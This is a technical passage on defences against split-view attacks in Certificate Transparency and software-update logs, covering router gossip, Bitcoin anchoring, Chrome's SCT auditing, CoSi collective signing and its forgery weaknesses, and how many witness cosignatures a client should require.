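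*Aggregation-Based Certificate Transparency Gossip* (Dahlberg, Pulls and colleagues, 2018) proposed that routers collect the checkpoints that pass through them, so that gossip might work even if browsers and websites didn't change their software.

The scheme needs clients that fetch checkpoints from logs without encryption. A router on the route detects the packet, copies it to a separate machine, the challenger, and forwards the original unchanged. Perhaps once a day, the challenger requests proof from the log that the collected checkpoints are consistent with its newest one. The request goes through an anonymity network such as Tor, so the log's operator can't tell which challenger sent it. An operator who has forked the log's history for one region therefore can't tell which version the proof should match. If the operator picks the wrong one, the challenger detects the inconsistency. Users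 behind the router don't have to do anything and may not know that it is protecting them.

An attacker who could tell which routers were collecting checkpoints would avoid them, so Dahlberg and colleagues tested whether collecting slows a router down. They found no slowdown for ordinary checkpoints on a programmable network card running at 10 gigabits per second. Linux software on a single processor core slowed measurably above about 2 gigabits per second, and they estimated that it would need five cores to hide the collecting at 10 gigabits per second.

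They then measured how many users a modest deployment would cover. For 20 days in spring 2018 they traced routes from about 3,500 networks, which together hold 40 per cent of all IPv4 addresses, to a Google server that answered queries about logs and to a log run by NORDUnet, the Nordic research network. If the 32 largest networks collected checkpoints, they would cover 31.6 per cent of the sampled addresses on the way to Google and 58.1 per cent on the way to NORDUnet, or at least 13 and 23 per cent of all IPv4 addresses respectively. The figure for Google is lower because it has servers close to its users, so the traffic crosses fewer networks.

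The lower figure is more relevant to an attack, since an attacker can rent a server near the victim. Routes also barely changed during the 20 days, so a victim whose route missed every collecting router would probably stay unprotected for weeks.

The bigger problem was that the routers needed unencrypted traffic. Dahlberg and colleagues argued that checkpoints don't need to be secret because they are public and already signed, but conceded that the trend towards encrypting everything could undermine the idea. They were counting on clients that looked up checkpoints through the domain name system, the internet's directory of site names. No major browser now asks logs for inclusion proofs, so the routers would have little browser traffic to collect.

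### Writing the root into Bitcoin

Gossip detects a fork after the client has trusted it. The alternative was to publish each root somewhere expensive to fork and have the client reject any root not published there.

*Contour* (Al-Bassam and Meiklejohn, 2017) used Bitcoin to guard against split views. Bitcoin is a public ledger of payments. Computers called miners compete to extend it, and about every ten minutes one of them adds a block of transactions and earns new coins. To add a block, a miner must find a version of it whose hash falls below a set threshold, which takes an enormous number of guesses. Every block contains the hash of the one before it, so rewriting the ledger means repeating that work.

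Contour is meant for software updates. The publisher hashes a batch of packages into a Merkle tree and puts the root in a small Bitcoin payment from an address that every client knows. Once the payment is in a block, and six more blocks have followed if the client applies the usual rule, the publisher sends each client the package with about 1.3 kilobytes of proof. The proof shows that the package is in the tree and that the payment is in the block. The client holds a short header for every Bitcoin block and installs the package only if the proof matches one of them. Monitors read all payments from the publisher's address and fetch the packages they commit to. A split view would require clients and monitors to see different Bitcoin ledgers.

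An attacker who controls the victim's network can try to supply the second ledger. The attacker blocks the real blocks and feeds the victim privately made ones, but each private block still has to meet Bitcoin's threshold. Al-Bassam and Meiklejohn worked out what that would cost at December 2017 prices:

- A block took 2^48 × D / (2^16 − 1) guesses on average, where D is Bitcoin's published difficulty, then about 1.35 trillion. That is roughly 5.8 × 10^21 guesses, or $15,908 of electricity on the best machine then available. Six blocks cost $95,448.
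- That machine made 14 trillion guesses a second and cost $2,400. An attacker willing to take a week over six blocks needed 3,417 machines, which brings the total to about $8.3 million.
- In that slow attack the victim would see a block only every 1.4 days. If the client (Contour calls the checking software an auditor) raises the alarm when three hours pass without a new block, the attacker needs 38,263 machines, which cost about $91.8 million.
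- An attacker who couldn't cut the victim off would have to outpace the whole Bitcoin network, at about $2 billion for machines alone.

The $91.8 million is a 2017 price, and the difficulty, the machines and the value of the coins have all changed since. It also assumes average luck. An attacker with just enough machines to find one block every three hours on average has a (1 − 1/e)^6, or about 6 per cent, chance of finding each of six blocks in time. A 90 per cent chance would take about four times as many machines. But the estimate also assumes that the attacker buys every machine new. An established miner already owns them and would mostly lose the reward for six blocks, which Al-Bassam and Meiklejohn put at $871,500. In 2017, 38,263 machines were about 4.5 per cent of the network's computing power, so a state with influence over a large miner might have paid far less than $91.8 million.

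Running the system honestly was cheap. Al-Bassam and Meiklejohn tried it on the software archive of Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, which then held about 980,000 packages. With four batches a day, the Bitcoin fees came to $16.84 daily. But the fee for one payment had risen from $0.28 to $4.21 during that year, so the cost was hard to predict. Six blocks also take about an hour, which is tolerable for software updates but not for a website that needs a certificate immediately. In *Split-View Attack Protection for Transparency Systems*, Fasllija identifies this delay, and the need for every client to follow a blockchain, as barriers to adoption.

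### Why gossip didn't spread

The most damaging objection to gossip is that an attacker who controls the victim's connection can block it along with everything else. Nordberg and colleagues replied that attacks usually end, so a browser should store what it saw and keep trying to send it. They also wanted browsers to send gossip over the same encrypted connection as the page, so that an attacker couldn't block the gossip without also blocking the page.

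Browsers have finite storage, so an attacker could flood the victim's browser with material until it deleted the evidence. The draft prevents this for checkpoints. Browsers exchange only checkpoints less than 14 days old, from logs that issue at most one an hour, so there are never more than 336 genuine ones per log. With 20 logs that is under 7 megabytes, and the browser never needs to delete any of them early. The number of certificates has no such limit, so the browser must eventually delete some, and Nordberg and colleagues could only make flooding harder. An attacker who controls the connection for more than 14 days can also defeat checkpoint exchange, because the checkpoints become too old to share. The remaining defenses are then SCT Feedback and the auditor of last resort.

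Gossip did not protect software updates well. Al-Bassam and Meiklejohn point out that a malicious update can switch off gossip as soon as it is installed. Dahlberg and colleagues accept that no method that checks afterwards can help an isolated client. Contour does better because a client that stops receiving blocks stops accepting updates. Witness cosigning also does better because third parties sign a checkpoint before the client accepts it.

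Gossip also detects a fork only after the attack, so someone shown a forged bank page has already typed their password by the time a website or router notices. Defenders of gossip argued that the risk of detection would deter attackers. There are far fewer logs than certificate authorities, browsers drop logs that misbehave, and an attacker who has worked to capture a log won't want to lose it by targeting someone who might be gossiping. Dahlberg and colleagues thought this could protect even people whose routers collect nothing, provided the attacker can't tell who is covered. That seems right for a log operator with a business to lose, but a thief with a stolen key has much less to lose, and a state that ordered the fork may not care what happens to the log afterwards.

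Privacy shaped the designs more than any other objection. A certificate names a website, so sending it to anyone but that website reveals a visit. Ben Laurie argued in a March 2015 message to the IETF group that exchanging checkpoints realistically raised no privacy issue, because if everybody exchanged them, everybody would have all of them. That holds for common checkpoints, but rare ones can be used to track a user. Nordberg and colleagues describe two cooperating sites, the first of which gives a user's browser several uncommon checkpoints that the second recognises when the user arrives. The 14-day limit and the limit of one an hour exist to keep any checkpoint from being rare. Nordberg and colleagues admitted in their reply to the review that 14 days was a guess, and according to the draft, testing the defence would take real-world data that nobody had.

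Websites would also have to install gossip software, browsers would have to send the messages, and someone would have to run the auditors. Each group of designers had found a way to need fewer participants, which made the numbers manageable on paper. Chuat and colleagues needed one very popular site, Dahlberg and colleagues needed 32 networks, and Contour's publisher could be a volunteer acting without Debian's permission.

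What was missing, I would argue from how Certificate Transparency itself spread, was anyone able to insist.

According to the internet security blog Educated Guesswork, logging certificates did little for the customers of any authority that adopted it, and Google planned to have Chrome trust only logged certificates. Nobody imposed a similar requirement for gossip. Gossip has done better where one company writes the software at both ends, as Apple does for its Messages app.

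### What Chrome runs instead

Chrome's engineers first planned to check logs directly. In a design begun in 2015, Ryan Sleevi and Eran Messeri proposed that Google send every copy of Chrome the same fresh, verified checkpoints, and that the browser fetch inclusion proofs through the domain name system. This would have made it very hard to show Chrome users different views of a log without Google's help. They built the parts needed for an experiment, but Chrome doesn't check inclusion this way today.

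For years Chrome relied on its rule that one promise had to come from a Google log, instead of on gossip, until that rule ended on April 15, 2022, according to Hardenize's *Certificate Transparency SCT Auditing*. Hardenize noted in *Chrome removes one Google log requirement from CT policy* that other logs could then collude to hide a certificate. Chrome guards against this by auditing a sample of the promises.

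*Opt-in SCT Auditing* (Stark and Thompson, 2020) describes the first version, which samples certificates from volunteers' browsers. Google looks for these certificates in its own copies of the logs, so other log operators learn nothing about who visited which site. Chrome began doing this in version 90 for people who had turned on Enhanced Safe Browsing. *Chrome's next stage of SCT auditing* (DeBlasio, 2021) announced a plan to cover everyone who hadn't turned Safe Browsing off.

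These ordinary users get a more private check. Chrome picks one promise from a sampled certificate and first looks for it in a built-in list of 1,024 popular ones. If it isn't there, Chrome sends Google only the first 20 bits of the log entry's hash. The source file *sct auditing reporter* sets that length. Google returns the endings of all the hashes it knows that begin with those bits, and Chrome checks whether the entry's hash is among them. Chrome uploads the certificate and the site's name only if the entry is missing when it should be there. DeBlasio confirmed in 2023, in the thread *How does the certificate transparency check in Chrome work?*, that people who turn off Safe Browsing get no auditing.

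Google compares certificates with its own copy of each log, so this check can catch a split view as well as a broken promise, because a certificate that exists only in the victim's version of the log is missing from Google's. But the sample is small. When a doctoral student at MIT asked Chrome's engineers about it in *Questions about SCT Auditing in Chrome* (Lehmkuhl, 2024), Chris Thompson answered that Chrome samples one connection in 10,000 and that most users would make few audits or none. At that rate, a false certificate shown once to each of 10,000 people has a 63 per cent chance of entering the sample. An attack as large as the one on Google's users in Iran would have entered it about 30 times, if the reports had got through.

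Stark and Thompson acknowledge that an attacker can block reports while the victim stays on the attacker's network, or watch the traffic beforehand and avoid attacking the volunteers. The first version tried to send each report only once. In October 2020, Thompson's *Retrying and persisting SCT audit reports* proposed storing failed reports and trying again. Tom Ritter, who co-wrote the gossip draft, replied to DeBlasio's announcement by asking whether an attacker could stop a lookup by flooding Google's server. He also warned that the planned 12-byte hashes were too short, since an attacker could keep varying a false certificate until its shortened hash matched that of a legitimate one. DeBlasio agreed that the length would probably have to increase.

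Lehmkuhl also found a privacy weakness. A 20-bit prefix has about a million possible values, and more than 95 per cent of page loads go to the million most popular sites, so a prefix usually narrows the user's visit to about two likely sites. DeBlasio called this an oversight but a small compromise, because any one browser rarely sends a query.

DeBlasio said the auditor "isn't an effective tool against a targeted attack" but works well for finding logs that misbehave by accident. It had recently caught a log called Sabre 2025h1 failing to keep promises in time. To protect a single target, Chrome would have to sample several orders of magnitude more connections, and the current lookup would then reveal too much.

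Lehmkuhl suggested checking popular sites far more often with private information retrieval, a cryptographic method that lets a browser look up a record without the server learning which one. Heimberger, then at the network company Cloudflare, also favoured this method in the talk *SCT Auditing*. Browsers could instead send queries through a proxy, but this works only if the proxy and the log don't collude, and somebody watching the traffic may still learn something from it.

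The audit therefore depends on Google's copy of the logs being correct. Stark and Thompson accept this dependence in a section headed "Security against Google". They wanted to drop the Google-log rule so that issuing certificates no longer depended on Google, and to show that other browsers could manage without the rule. They had no doubts about Google's own staff. This is less reassuring for a user worried about a state, because an American order that reached two log operators could reach Google too, and a false entry in Google's copy would make the audit pass.

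The file *sct_reporting_service.cc* in Chromium 139, a 2025 release of the open-source project behind Chrome, still contained the reporting code. Treitz's 2026 analysis describes the same arrangement.

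## Collective signing by thousands of witnesses, 2015 to 2020

Gossip and Chrome's audit both look for a fork after the client has trusted it, and both fail if the attacker can keep the victim's messages from getting out. In 2015, Syta and colleagues proposed witness cosigning, in which the check comes first. An authority must show each statement to a group of independent witnesses before giving it to anyone else, and clients reject any statement without enough of the witnesses' signatures. The client's software includes the witnesses' public keys, so the client can check the signatures without contacting anyone, even on a network that the attacker controls.

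In November, Syta, Tamas and colleagues (2015) presented *Decentralizing Authorities (such as CT log servers)* to the IETF group that was drafting the gossip standard. Besides the familiar objections about blocking and privacy, they pointed out that gossip can't protect users of Tails, an operating system that keeps no data after shutdown and so has no old checkpoints to compare. A client that requires cosignatures doesn't need old checkpoints.

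If a client requires signatures from f + 1 witnesses, an attacker who holds the authority's key and the keys of f witnesses must still show the false statement to an honest witness to get the last signature. That witness usually can't tell whether a certificate is false, but it can check that a log's new record contains the correct hash of the previous one, that a timestamp isn't hours off, or that a publisher has released only one program under a given version number. Ideally it also publishes whatever it signs, so that a false statement could still be signed but would not be secret, according to a slide in the 2015 talk.

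An authority that cannot sign in secret is also a less useful target for a thief or a government. Syta and colleagues call the arrangement a "Ulysses pact", after the hero who had his sailors tie him to the mast. A phone maker whose devices required witness signatures could still obey an order to sign special software for one suspect's phone, but it would have to show the software to its witnesses first.

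Cosigning does not prevent split views if the client requires too few signatures. A log could show one history to half of the witnesses and another to the rest, and each half would honestly cosign what it saw. Syta and colleagues note this in a footnote and propose requiring enough signatures that any two groups of signers share an honest witness.

The group of witnesses also cannot be open to everyone, because an attacker could join under many false identities. Anyone can gossip, however, so Syta and colleagues regarded cosigning as a complement to gossip.

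### Why one signature can stand for many

Syta and colleagues designed the CoSi protocol to let thousands of witnesses cosign a statement by compressing all their signatures into one. An ordinary modern signature takes 64 bytes, so attaching 8,192 of them separately would take half a megabyte, and the client would have to check each one. Syta and colleagues imagined the operators of the more than 1,000 top-level internet domains cosigning the root of the domain name system, and hundreds of certificate authorities cosigning each other's certificates.

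CoSi uses Schnorr signatures, which need a set of numbers where raising a fixed number G to a power is easy but working out the power from the result is infeasible. The powers of G repeat after q steps, where q is a very large prime, so arithmetic on exponents keeps only the remainder after division by q.

A signer has a random secret key x and publishes X = G^x. To sign a statement S, the signer

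- picks a fresh random number v and computes the commit V = G^v;
- computes the challenge c = H(V ‖ S), the hash of the commit followed by the statement;
- computes the response r = v − cx.

The signature is the pair (c, r). To check it, a client computes V' = G^r X^c and accepts if H(V' ‖ S) equals c. The check works because G^r X^c = G^(v − cx) · G^(cx) = G^v, which is the original commit. Someone without x can't calculate the response r, and r doesn't reveal x because v is secret.

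Multiplying powers of G adds their exponents, and this lets several witnesses produce one signature. Three witnesses with public keys X1, X2 and X3 have the combined key X = X1 · X2 · X3. Each picks its own v and publishes its own commit, and the product of the commits is V. All three use the same challenge, c = H(V ‖ S). Each witness i returns ri = vi − c·xi, and the sum of the responses is r. The client then computes

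G^r X^c = G^((v1 + v2 + v3) − c(x1 + x2 + x3)) · G^(c(x1 + x2 + x3)) = G^(v1 + v2 + v3) = V.

This is the same check as for one signer, and it takes the same work whether three witnesses signed or 8,000.

In a small example, suppose G is 2 and we keep only remainders after division by 23. The powers of 2 then repeat every 11 steps, so we keep only the remainders of exponents after division by 11. Suppose the hash of the combined commit and the statement gives c = 6.

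| | Witness 1 | Witness 2 | Witness 3 | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret key x | 3 | 4 | 9 | nobody computes it |
| Public key 2^x | 8 | 16 | 6 | 9 (product) |
| Random number v | 2 | 7 | 5 | nobody computes it |
| Commit 2^v | 4 | 13 | 9 | 8 (product) |
| Response v − 6x | 6 | 5 | 6 | 6 (sum) |

The client receives the signature (6, 6) and knows the combined key 9. Working modulo 23, it computes 2^6 = 18 and 9^6 = 3, then multiplies them to get 8. This matches the combined commit, so hashing it with the statement gives 6 again.

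A dishonest witness could publish G^x divided by another witness's public key as its own key. The two keys would then multiply to G^x, and the dishonest witness could sign for both alone. CoSi therefore requires each witness to sign its own public key, which it can do only if it knows the matching secret.

### Four passes through a tree

An authority that exchanged messages with thousands of witnesses directly would spend most of its time on those messages. CoSi arranges the witnesses in a tree with the authority, called the leader, at the top. With 16 branches at each point, the leader talks to 16 witnesses, each of them talks to 16 more, and so on. Each signature takes four phases:

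1. **Announcement.** The leader sends word down the tree that a round has started. It can include the statement, which gives the witnesses more time to check it.
2. **Commitment.** Each witness picks its random number and computes its commit. It waits for the commits from the witnesses below it, multiplies them with its own, and passes a single number up.
3. **Challenge.** The leader now has the product of all commits. It hashes this with the statement to get c, and sends c down the tree, along with the statement if the witnesses don't have it yet.
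4. **Response.** Each witness computes its response, adds the responses from below, and passes the sum up. The leader's total completes the signature.

The sum from any branch is a valid signature under the combined key of the witnesses in that branch. Each witness can therefore check the responses it receives from below and identify any witness that sends a wrong one. The tree affects only speed, and the leader can rearrange it at any time.

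### Missing witnesses and the client's rule

With thousands of witnesses, some will be offline. If the leader needed all of them, any one could block the authority. CoSi lets the leader go ahead without the missing witnesses and name them in the signature. The client then checks the signature against the product of the remaining keys. In the example above, if witness 3 is missing, the combined key is 8 × 16 = 128, which leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 23.

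The leader uses the shortest of three forms to record which witnesses signed: a list of those who didn't, a list of those who did, or one bit per witness. If almost all of them sign, the signature takes less than 100 bytes. With 8,192 witnesses, it takes at most about 1,100 bytes.

A witness that sends its commit and then disappears causes more trouble, because its commit is already part of the challenge. In the basic protocol the leader restarts the round without it, so malicious witnesses could take turns disappearing and delay a signature for a long time. Syta and colleagues sketched a remedy in which the challenge also covers a Merkle tree of the individual commits. The leader can then publish the missing witness's commit, with proof that it was in the tree, and the client divides it out of the combined commit. A witness can also falsely report that the witnesses below it are offline,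 so the leader tries to contact them by another route before dropping them.

Since the signature shows which witnesses took part, each client can set its own rule. It could require cosignatures from half of the witnesses, give some witnesses more weight than others, or require a threshold in each of several regions so that no one bloc could approve a statement alone. Syta and colleagues also suggest that a phone could require cosignatures from half the witnesses for an automatic update, but few or none when the owner unlocks the phone and installs the update by hand. The maker could then still ship updates if many witnesses quit or tried to extort it. However, an attacker who persuaded the owner to install a malicious update by hand could also exploit this exception.

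Even a strict rule doesn't protect an isolated client from old statements. A hostile network can offer a traveller a genuine, fully cosigned update that is two years old and has a known security hole. To prevent this, Syta and colleagues built a timestamp service on CoSi. The client sends it a random number, and every ten seconds the witnesses cosign the time together with the root of a tree of all the numbers received. The client gets back proof that its number is in the tree, which an attacker could not have prepared in advance. If an attacker blocks this exchange, the client knows that it has no proof of freshness.

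### What the tests measured

Syta and colleagues tested CoSi on DeterLab, a shared network laboratory, using up to 32 physical machines. Each machine ran up to 1,058 witness programs, for a total of up to 33,825 witnesses. The network added a round-trip delay of 200 milliseconds between any two witnesses to imitate servers spread around the world. They repeated the main measurements ten times.

With 8,192 witnesses, a round took slightly more than two seconds on average and always less than three. Above 8,192 witnesses, times rose faster, partly because many programs were competing for the same machines. When Syta and colleagues ran the same number of witnesses on 8, 16 and 32 machines, rounds were slower on fewer machines. They concluded that dedicated servers would probably do better.

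They also compared CoSi with three simpler or older methods:

- The leader collects a separate signature from each witness directly. This was faster than CoSi for small groups but became impractical beyond about 256 witnesses, because the leader had to receive and check every signature.
- The witnesses pass separate signatures up a tree and check them along the way. This also became impractical at about 256, since witnesses near the top had to check nearly everything.
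- The witnesses share a single secret key through a cryptographic protocol in which each of them sends something to every other. This failed beyond about 32.

To test how easily CoSi could be added to existing software, its developers changed Google's Certificate Transparency log server to attach a collective signature to each checkpoint. The change took about 315 lines of code and less than a week of one person's work. The log put the signature in a spare field that older clients ignore. Because the log's own signature covers that field, and a collective signature can't sign itself, the witnesses signed a copy of the checkpoint with the field left out.

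The change would not have protected browser users, whose software relies on the logs' signed promises. In the 2015 talk, Syta and colleagues assumed that browsers would soon fetch checkpoints and inclusion proofs, with the comment "but that's 'coming soon' anyway, right?" Having witnesses cosign the promises instead would not have worked, because a log could not have collected thousands of signatures on each one fast enough to keep up with the volume of certificates.

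The speed tests are convincing, but all the witnesses belonged to one research team, so the tests couldn't show whether thousands of independent organisations would agree to run witnesses.

### The leader who answers last

*On the Security of Two-Round Multi-Signatures* (2019), by Drijvers, Edalatnejad and colleagues, showed that CoSi and every similar scheme then known were open to forgery. Bryan Ford co-wrote both this paper and the CoSi paper. Syta and colleagues had written that CoSi's security followed directly from the structure of Schnorr signatures, but they never published a proof. Drijvers and colleagues found subtle errors in the published proofs of the other schemes and showed that known techniques could not prove any of them secure.

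The trouble is that a dishonest leader sees the witnesses' commits before choosing its own. Say it opens two rounds with the same witness at once, a and b, and receives the commits Va and Vb. It multiplies them to get V*, and computes c* = H(V* ‖ S*) for a false statement S* that it will never show to the witness. If it can arrange that the two real challenges add up to c*, the witness's two honest responses add up to

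ra + rb = (va + vb) − (ca + cb)x = v* − c*x,

where v* = va + vb. This is exactly the response the witness would have given if it had signed S*. The leader adds its own share and has a valid collective signature.

The leader can influence the real challenges because each is a hash that includes the leader's own commit, so each new commit it tries gives a new random challenge. With only two rounds, finding a pair with the right sum would take about 2^128 attempts, which is infeasible. But more rounds give many more combinations, and an algorithm that David Wagner published in 2002 searches them efficiently. Drijvers and colleagues estimate that a leader with 15 rounds open at once needs about 2^62 steps, and one with 127 needs about 2^45, which a modest budget would cover.

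Drijvers and colleagues noted that larger numbers would block this attack. That defence stopped working in 2020, when *On the (in)security of ROS*, by Benhamouda, Lepoint and colleagues, gave a fast solution to ROS, a puzzle about systems of equations that Claus Schnorr had described in 2001. With that solution, the forgery takes almost no computation.

In the new attack, the leader opens 256 rounds and prepares two possible commits of its own for each, which give two possible challenges, a_i and b_i. It gives round i the weight 2^i / (b_i − a_i), with i running from 0 to 255, so choosing b_i instead of a_i raises the weighted total of the challenges by exactly 2^i. The rounds therefore work like the digits of a binary number, and the leader can reach any total by choosing a_i or b_i in each round. It combines the witness's commits using the same weights, hashes the result with the false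 statement to get c*, and chooses the challenges that make the total c*. The weighted sum of the witness's responses is the forgery.

No search remains, and Benhamouda and colleagues report that the attack takes seconds on ordinary hardware. Using larger numbers adds little protection, because doubling their length only doubles the number of rounds required. With 128 rounds, the attack takes about 2^32 steps, which is still easy.

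This failure is especially serious for witness cosigning because CoSi was supposed to stop a malicious leader. A log acting as leader could open 256 rounds for genuine checkpoints and use them to forge a witness's signature on a forked checkpoint that the witness never saw. It could also treat the combined commit of all the honest witnesses as that of one signer and forge a signature for all of them together. The forged signature would pass the client's checks.

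The attack requires many rounds to be open at once, so a witness that finishes or abandons each round before starting the next is safe from it. That rule is practical for a witness that serves one log but awkward for one that uses the same key for many logs, because one slow or hostile leader could make the others wait.

### Repaired schemes

By 2021, cryptographers had several repairs, each with a different drawback. The most direct adds a round in which every signer sends a hash of its commit. Signers reveal their commits only after all the hashes have arrived, so the leader must choose its own commit before it sees anyone else's. This repair has a proof of security, but each signature takes an extra trip through the tree.

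Drijvers and colleagues proposed mBCJ, a scheme that keeps two rounds by deriving some of its parameters from the statement being signed, so that responses for one statement cannot be used to forge a signature on another. In their tests, 16,384 signers produced a signature in about two seconds. mBCJ used 20 per cent more bandwidth and 75 per cent more computation than CoSi, and its signatures took 160 bytes instead of 64.

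Navot and Tessaro, in *One-More Unforgeability for Multi- and Threshold Signatures*, later found that after an honest signer signs a statement with one group under mBCJ, an attacker can make a signature on the same statement that appears to come from a different group. This attack, which the original proof doesn't rule out, means that the list of signers isn't entirely reliable. The damage to a log's clients looks small, because the honest witness did see the statement, and the attacker must know the secret keys of the signers it swaps in, so it could have signed with those keys anyway.

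*MuSig2*, by Nick, Ruffing and Seurin, describes a two-round scheme that produces ordinary Schnorr signatures. Each signer sends at least two commits, then combines them in proportions set by a hash of everyone's commits and the message. If a dishonest leader tries a different commit of its own, the proportions change, which changes the honest signer's effective commit, and the leader no longer has a fixed V* to aim at. MuSig2 also passes the stricter test that mBCJ failed. The first version of FROST, a related scheme in which any sufficiently large subset of the signers can sign, had the same weakness, and its designers changed it in a similar way in July 2020.

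BLS signatures avoid the problem because they have no commits. A witness hashes the statement to a point on an elliptic curve and raises that point to its secret key, and anyone can multiply the results together. Syta and colleagues had already suggested BLS for unreliable networks, since it takes one trip through the tree instead of two. But it needs curves with an additional operation, called a pairing, which standard signature software often doesn't support.

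### Why later witnesses sign separately

The repairs made large-scale collective signing possible again, but the logs that adopted witnesses went back to attaching each witness's signature separately, because their operators expected perhaps a dozen witnesses, not thousands. Syta and colleagues had said that separate signatures are practical for tens of witnesses or even a few hundred, and had found them faster for small groups in their measurements. Ten ordinary signatures take 640 bytes. Collective signing would save most of that, but the saving matters little to someone downloading a software update.

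Separate signatures also need no coordination, so no witness can delay another. Each witness signs in one step, using standard, well-studied software, so a dishonest log has no open signing round to exploit.

Control over the list of witnesses was another reason. In CoSi the authority chooses its witnesses and publishes the list, so it controls who supervises it. The designers of Sigsum, a log for signed checksums of software and other data, preferred to let a log accept cosignatures from almost any witness, and to let software publishers and users decide which ones to trust. A publisher can delete the signatures it doesn't want before passing on the rest. Signatures can't be removed from a finished Schnorr aggregate, because the challenge is a hash that covers every signer's commit, and removing one would change it.

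Witnesses also don't all sign the same message. *Transparency Log Cosignatures*, which specifies the format, has each witness add the current time to the checkpoint and state that this is the largest consistent version of the log it has seen. Two witnesses that sign a second apart therefore sign different messages and have no common challenge to answer. They could agree on a time first, but that would require coordination again. BLS can combine signatures on different messages, but the client's work then grows with the number of messages.

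Saving space may become more important again. The same specification now recommends ML-DSA-44 signatures for new deployments. Quantum computers are not expected to break them, but each takes 2,420 bytes, so ten would take about 24 kilobytes. CoSi, MuSig2 and BLS can't solve this problem because a large quantum computer could work out their secret keys.

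## How many cosignatures a client must demand

When every witness signs separately, the client has to decide how many signatures are enough. Meiklejohn and colleagues worked out an answer in 2020 for a protocol in which the witnesses number in the tens instead of thousands and never communicate with one another. As in CoSi, each client sets its own quorum, the number or combination of cosignatures it requires before accepting a checkpoint. Chrome, for example, could require a certain number and also insist that one come from a witness run by Google.

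The log first sends its new checkpoint to every witness. Each online witness checks the log's signature and replies with the newest checkpoint it has stored. The log must then prove that the new checkpoint extends the stored one. If the proof is valid, the witness stores the new checkpoint. If the proof is invalid, the witness can send it and both checkpoints to an auditor. A checkpoint takes 112 bytes, so a witness can keep millions of them in a few hundred megabytes.

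To update, a client asks every witness for its most recent checkpoints from the log, and the witnesses sign what they send. The client accepts the newest checkpoint that at least Q witnesses have signed. It asks each witness for several checkpoints because a witness that was briefly offline may have missed the latest one. If no checkpoint has enough signatures, the client tries again. In later systems the log collects the cosignatures itself, but Q is calculated the same way.

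### Why fewer than a third may be dishonest

Suppose there are N witnesses, F of them are dishonest, and clients and monitors both demand Q cosignatures. To carry out a split-view attack, the log needs Q cosignatures on the victim's history and Q on the public one.

An honest witness signs only one of the two histories, since the log cannot give it a consistency proof that leads from one to the other. A dishonest witness signs both. The log can therefore collect N − F signatures from honest witnesses and 2F from dishonest ones, which makes N + F in total. The attack is possible if 2Q is at most N + F, so a safe quorum needs

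2Q > N + F.

Dishonest witnesses can also refuse to sign. The log then has only the N − F honest ones, and if Q is larger than that, F witnesses can stop the log. So the quorum also needs

Q ≤ N − F.

Doubling the second condition and joining it to the first gives N + F < 2Q ≤ 2N − 2F, and therefore 3F < N. A quorum can meet both conditions only if fewer than a third of the witnesses are dishonest, in which case Q = N − F does. For example, if three of ten witnesses are dishonest, Q must be more than 6.5 and at most 7, so 7 works. If four are dishonest, Q would have to be more than 7 and at most 6, which is impossible.

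Lemma 4.1 in the paper derives the first condition by counting overlaps. Let the number of witnesses be N = VF + 1 and the quorum be Q = (V + 1)F/2 + 1. Then 2Q = N + F + 1, which is one more signature than the attacker can collect. Any two groups of Q witnesses therefore share at least F + 1 members. Since only F witnesses are dishonest, at least one honest witness signed both checkpoints, so one history must extend the other. With V = 3, the quorum is 2F + 1 out of 3F + 1, the usual two-thirds rule for reaching agreement among computers when some may be dishonest.

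Honest witnesses also go offline, and the paper's Theorem 4.2 limits how many can be offline at once. Suppose a share U of all N witnesses is online, including all F dishonest ones, which refuse to answer. The client can reach U × N − F honest witnesses and needs Q of them, so U must be at least (Q + F)/N. With 3F + 1 witnesses and a quorum of 2F + 1, U must be 1, so no witness can ever be offline. Meiklejohn and colleagues didn't consider that realistic, so their simulations assume a smaller share of dishonest witnesses. With 25 witnesses, 6 of them dishonest, and a quorum of 16, U must be at least 22/25, or 88 per cent.

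The theorem guarantees only that the client will eventually succeed. If each of those 19 honest witnesses were online 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, at least 16 of them would be online about 89 per cent of the time, so a client would have to repeat roughly one request in nine.

### Fifteen witnesses and a quorum of eight

A simple majority of cosignatures does not rule out a split view. Any two majorities overlap, but they may share only one witness, and that witness may be dishonest.

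Dahlberg (2025), a developer of Sigsum, a log for signed checksums, suggested on the project's mailing list in January 2025 that users require 8 cosignatures from 15 witnesses. Niels Möller, another developer, pointed out that an attacker who controlled the log could then carry out a split-view attack with only one corrupt witness. The attacker would show one history to seven honest witnesses and another history to the other seven. The corrupt witness would sign both, so each history would have eight valid cosignatures.

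A quorum of nine stops this. The two histories would need 18 signatures between them, and the log can get only 16. It would need three corrupt witnesses, which would add up to exactly 18. In general, the attacker needs 2Q − N corrupt witnesses, so each extra cosignature the client demands forces the attacker to corrupt two more. In exchange, the log can afford one fewer absent witness. For 15 witnesses:

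| Quorum | Corrupt witnesses needed for a split view | Witnesses that can be missing |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 7 |
| 9 | 3 | 6 |
| 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 11 | 7 | 4 |
| 12 | 9 | 3 |
| 15 | 15 | 0 |

Möller still thought requiring 8 of 15 cosignatures was a reasonable start. The 15 witnesses were devices of one kind, and the easiest attack might be through their software updates, which could corrupt all of them as easily as one. No quorum size would help against that. Requiring nine cosignatures instead of eight would protect against the theft of a single device's key, but clients could then tolerate only six unavailable witnesses instead of seven.

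Small majorities have the same weakness. Requiring cosignatures from two of three witnesses, or three of five, fails if the log colludes with one corrupt witness. *Named policies for Sigsum* (Rudberg, 2026) describes a built-in test policy that requires two of three, with a comment that this should give reasonable reliability.

To carry out the attack, the log has to track which witnesses are on which side. Möller (2022) suggested making this harder by having the log commit to a checkpoint before it can identify the requesting witness. The *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, which logs and witnesses now share, doesn't do this. The log contacts each witness, so it can always identify them.

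### What it costs to demand them all

If the client demands every cosignature, an attacker must corrupt every witness to create a split view. But any one witness can then stop the log, either by failing or by refusing to sign. If 15 witnesses failed independently and each was online 99 per cent of the time, all of them would be online only 86 per cent of the time. If the client demanded only nine of the 15 cosignatures, each witness could be offline 10 per cent of the time and the log would still get enough cosignatures 99.97 per cent of the time.

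How much a delay matters depends on the use. A software publisher can usually wait an hour for a witness to restart, because it needs the witnesses only while preparing a release and users check the finished proof offline. A permanent shutdown is worse, because clients that require that witness's signature will reject every later release until somebody changes their rule. Despite this risk, the rule published for version 1.2.1 of age, a file-encryption tool, required cosignatures from both of the witnesses it listed. A split view would have required both witnesses to be corrupt, whereas under a two-of-three rule one corrupt witness would have been enough.

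### The simulations

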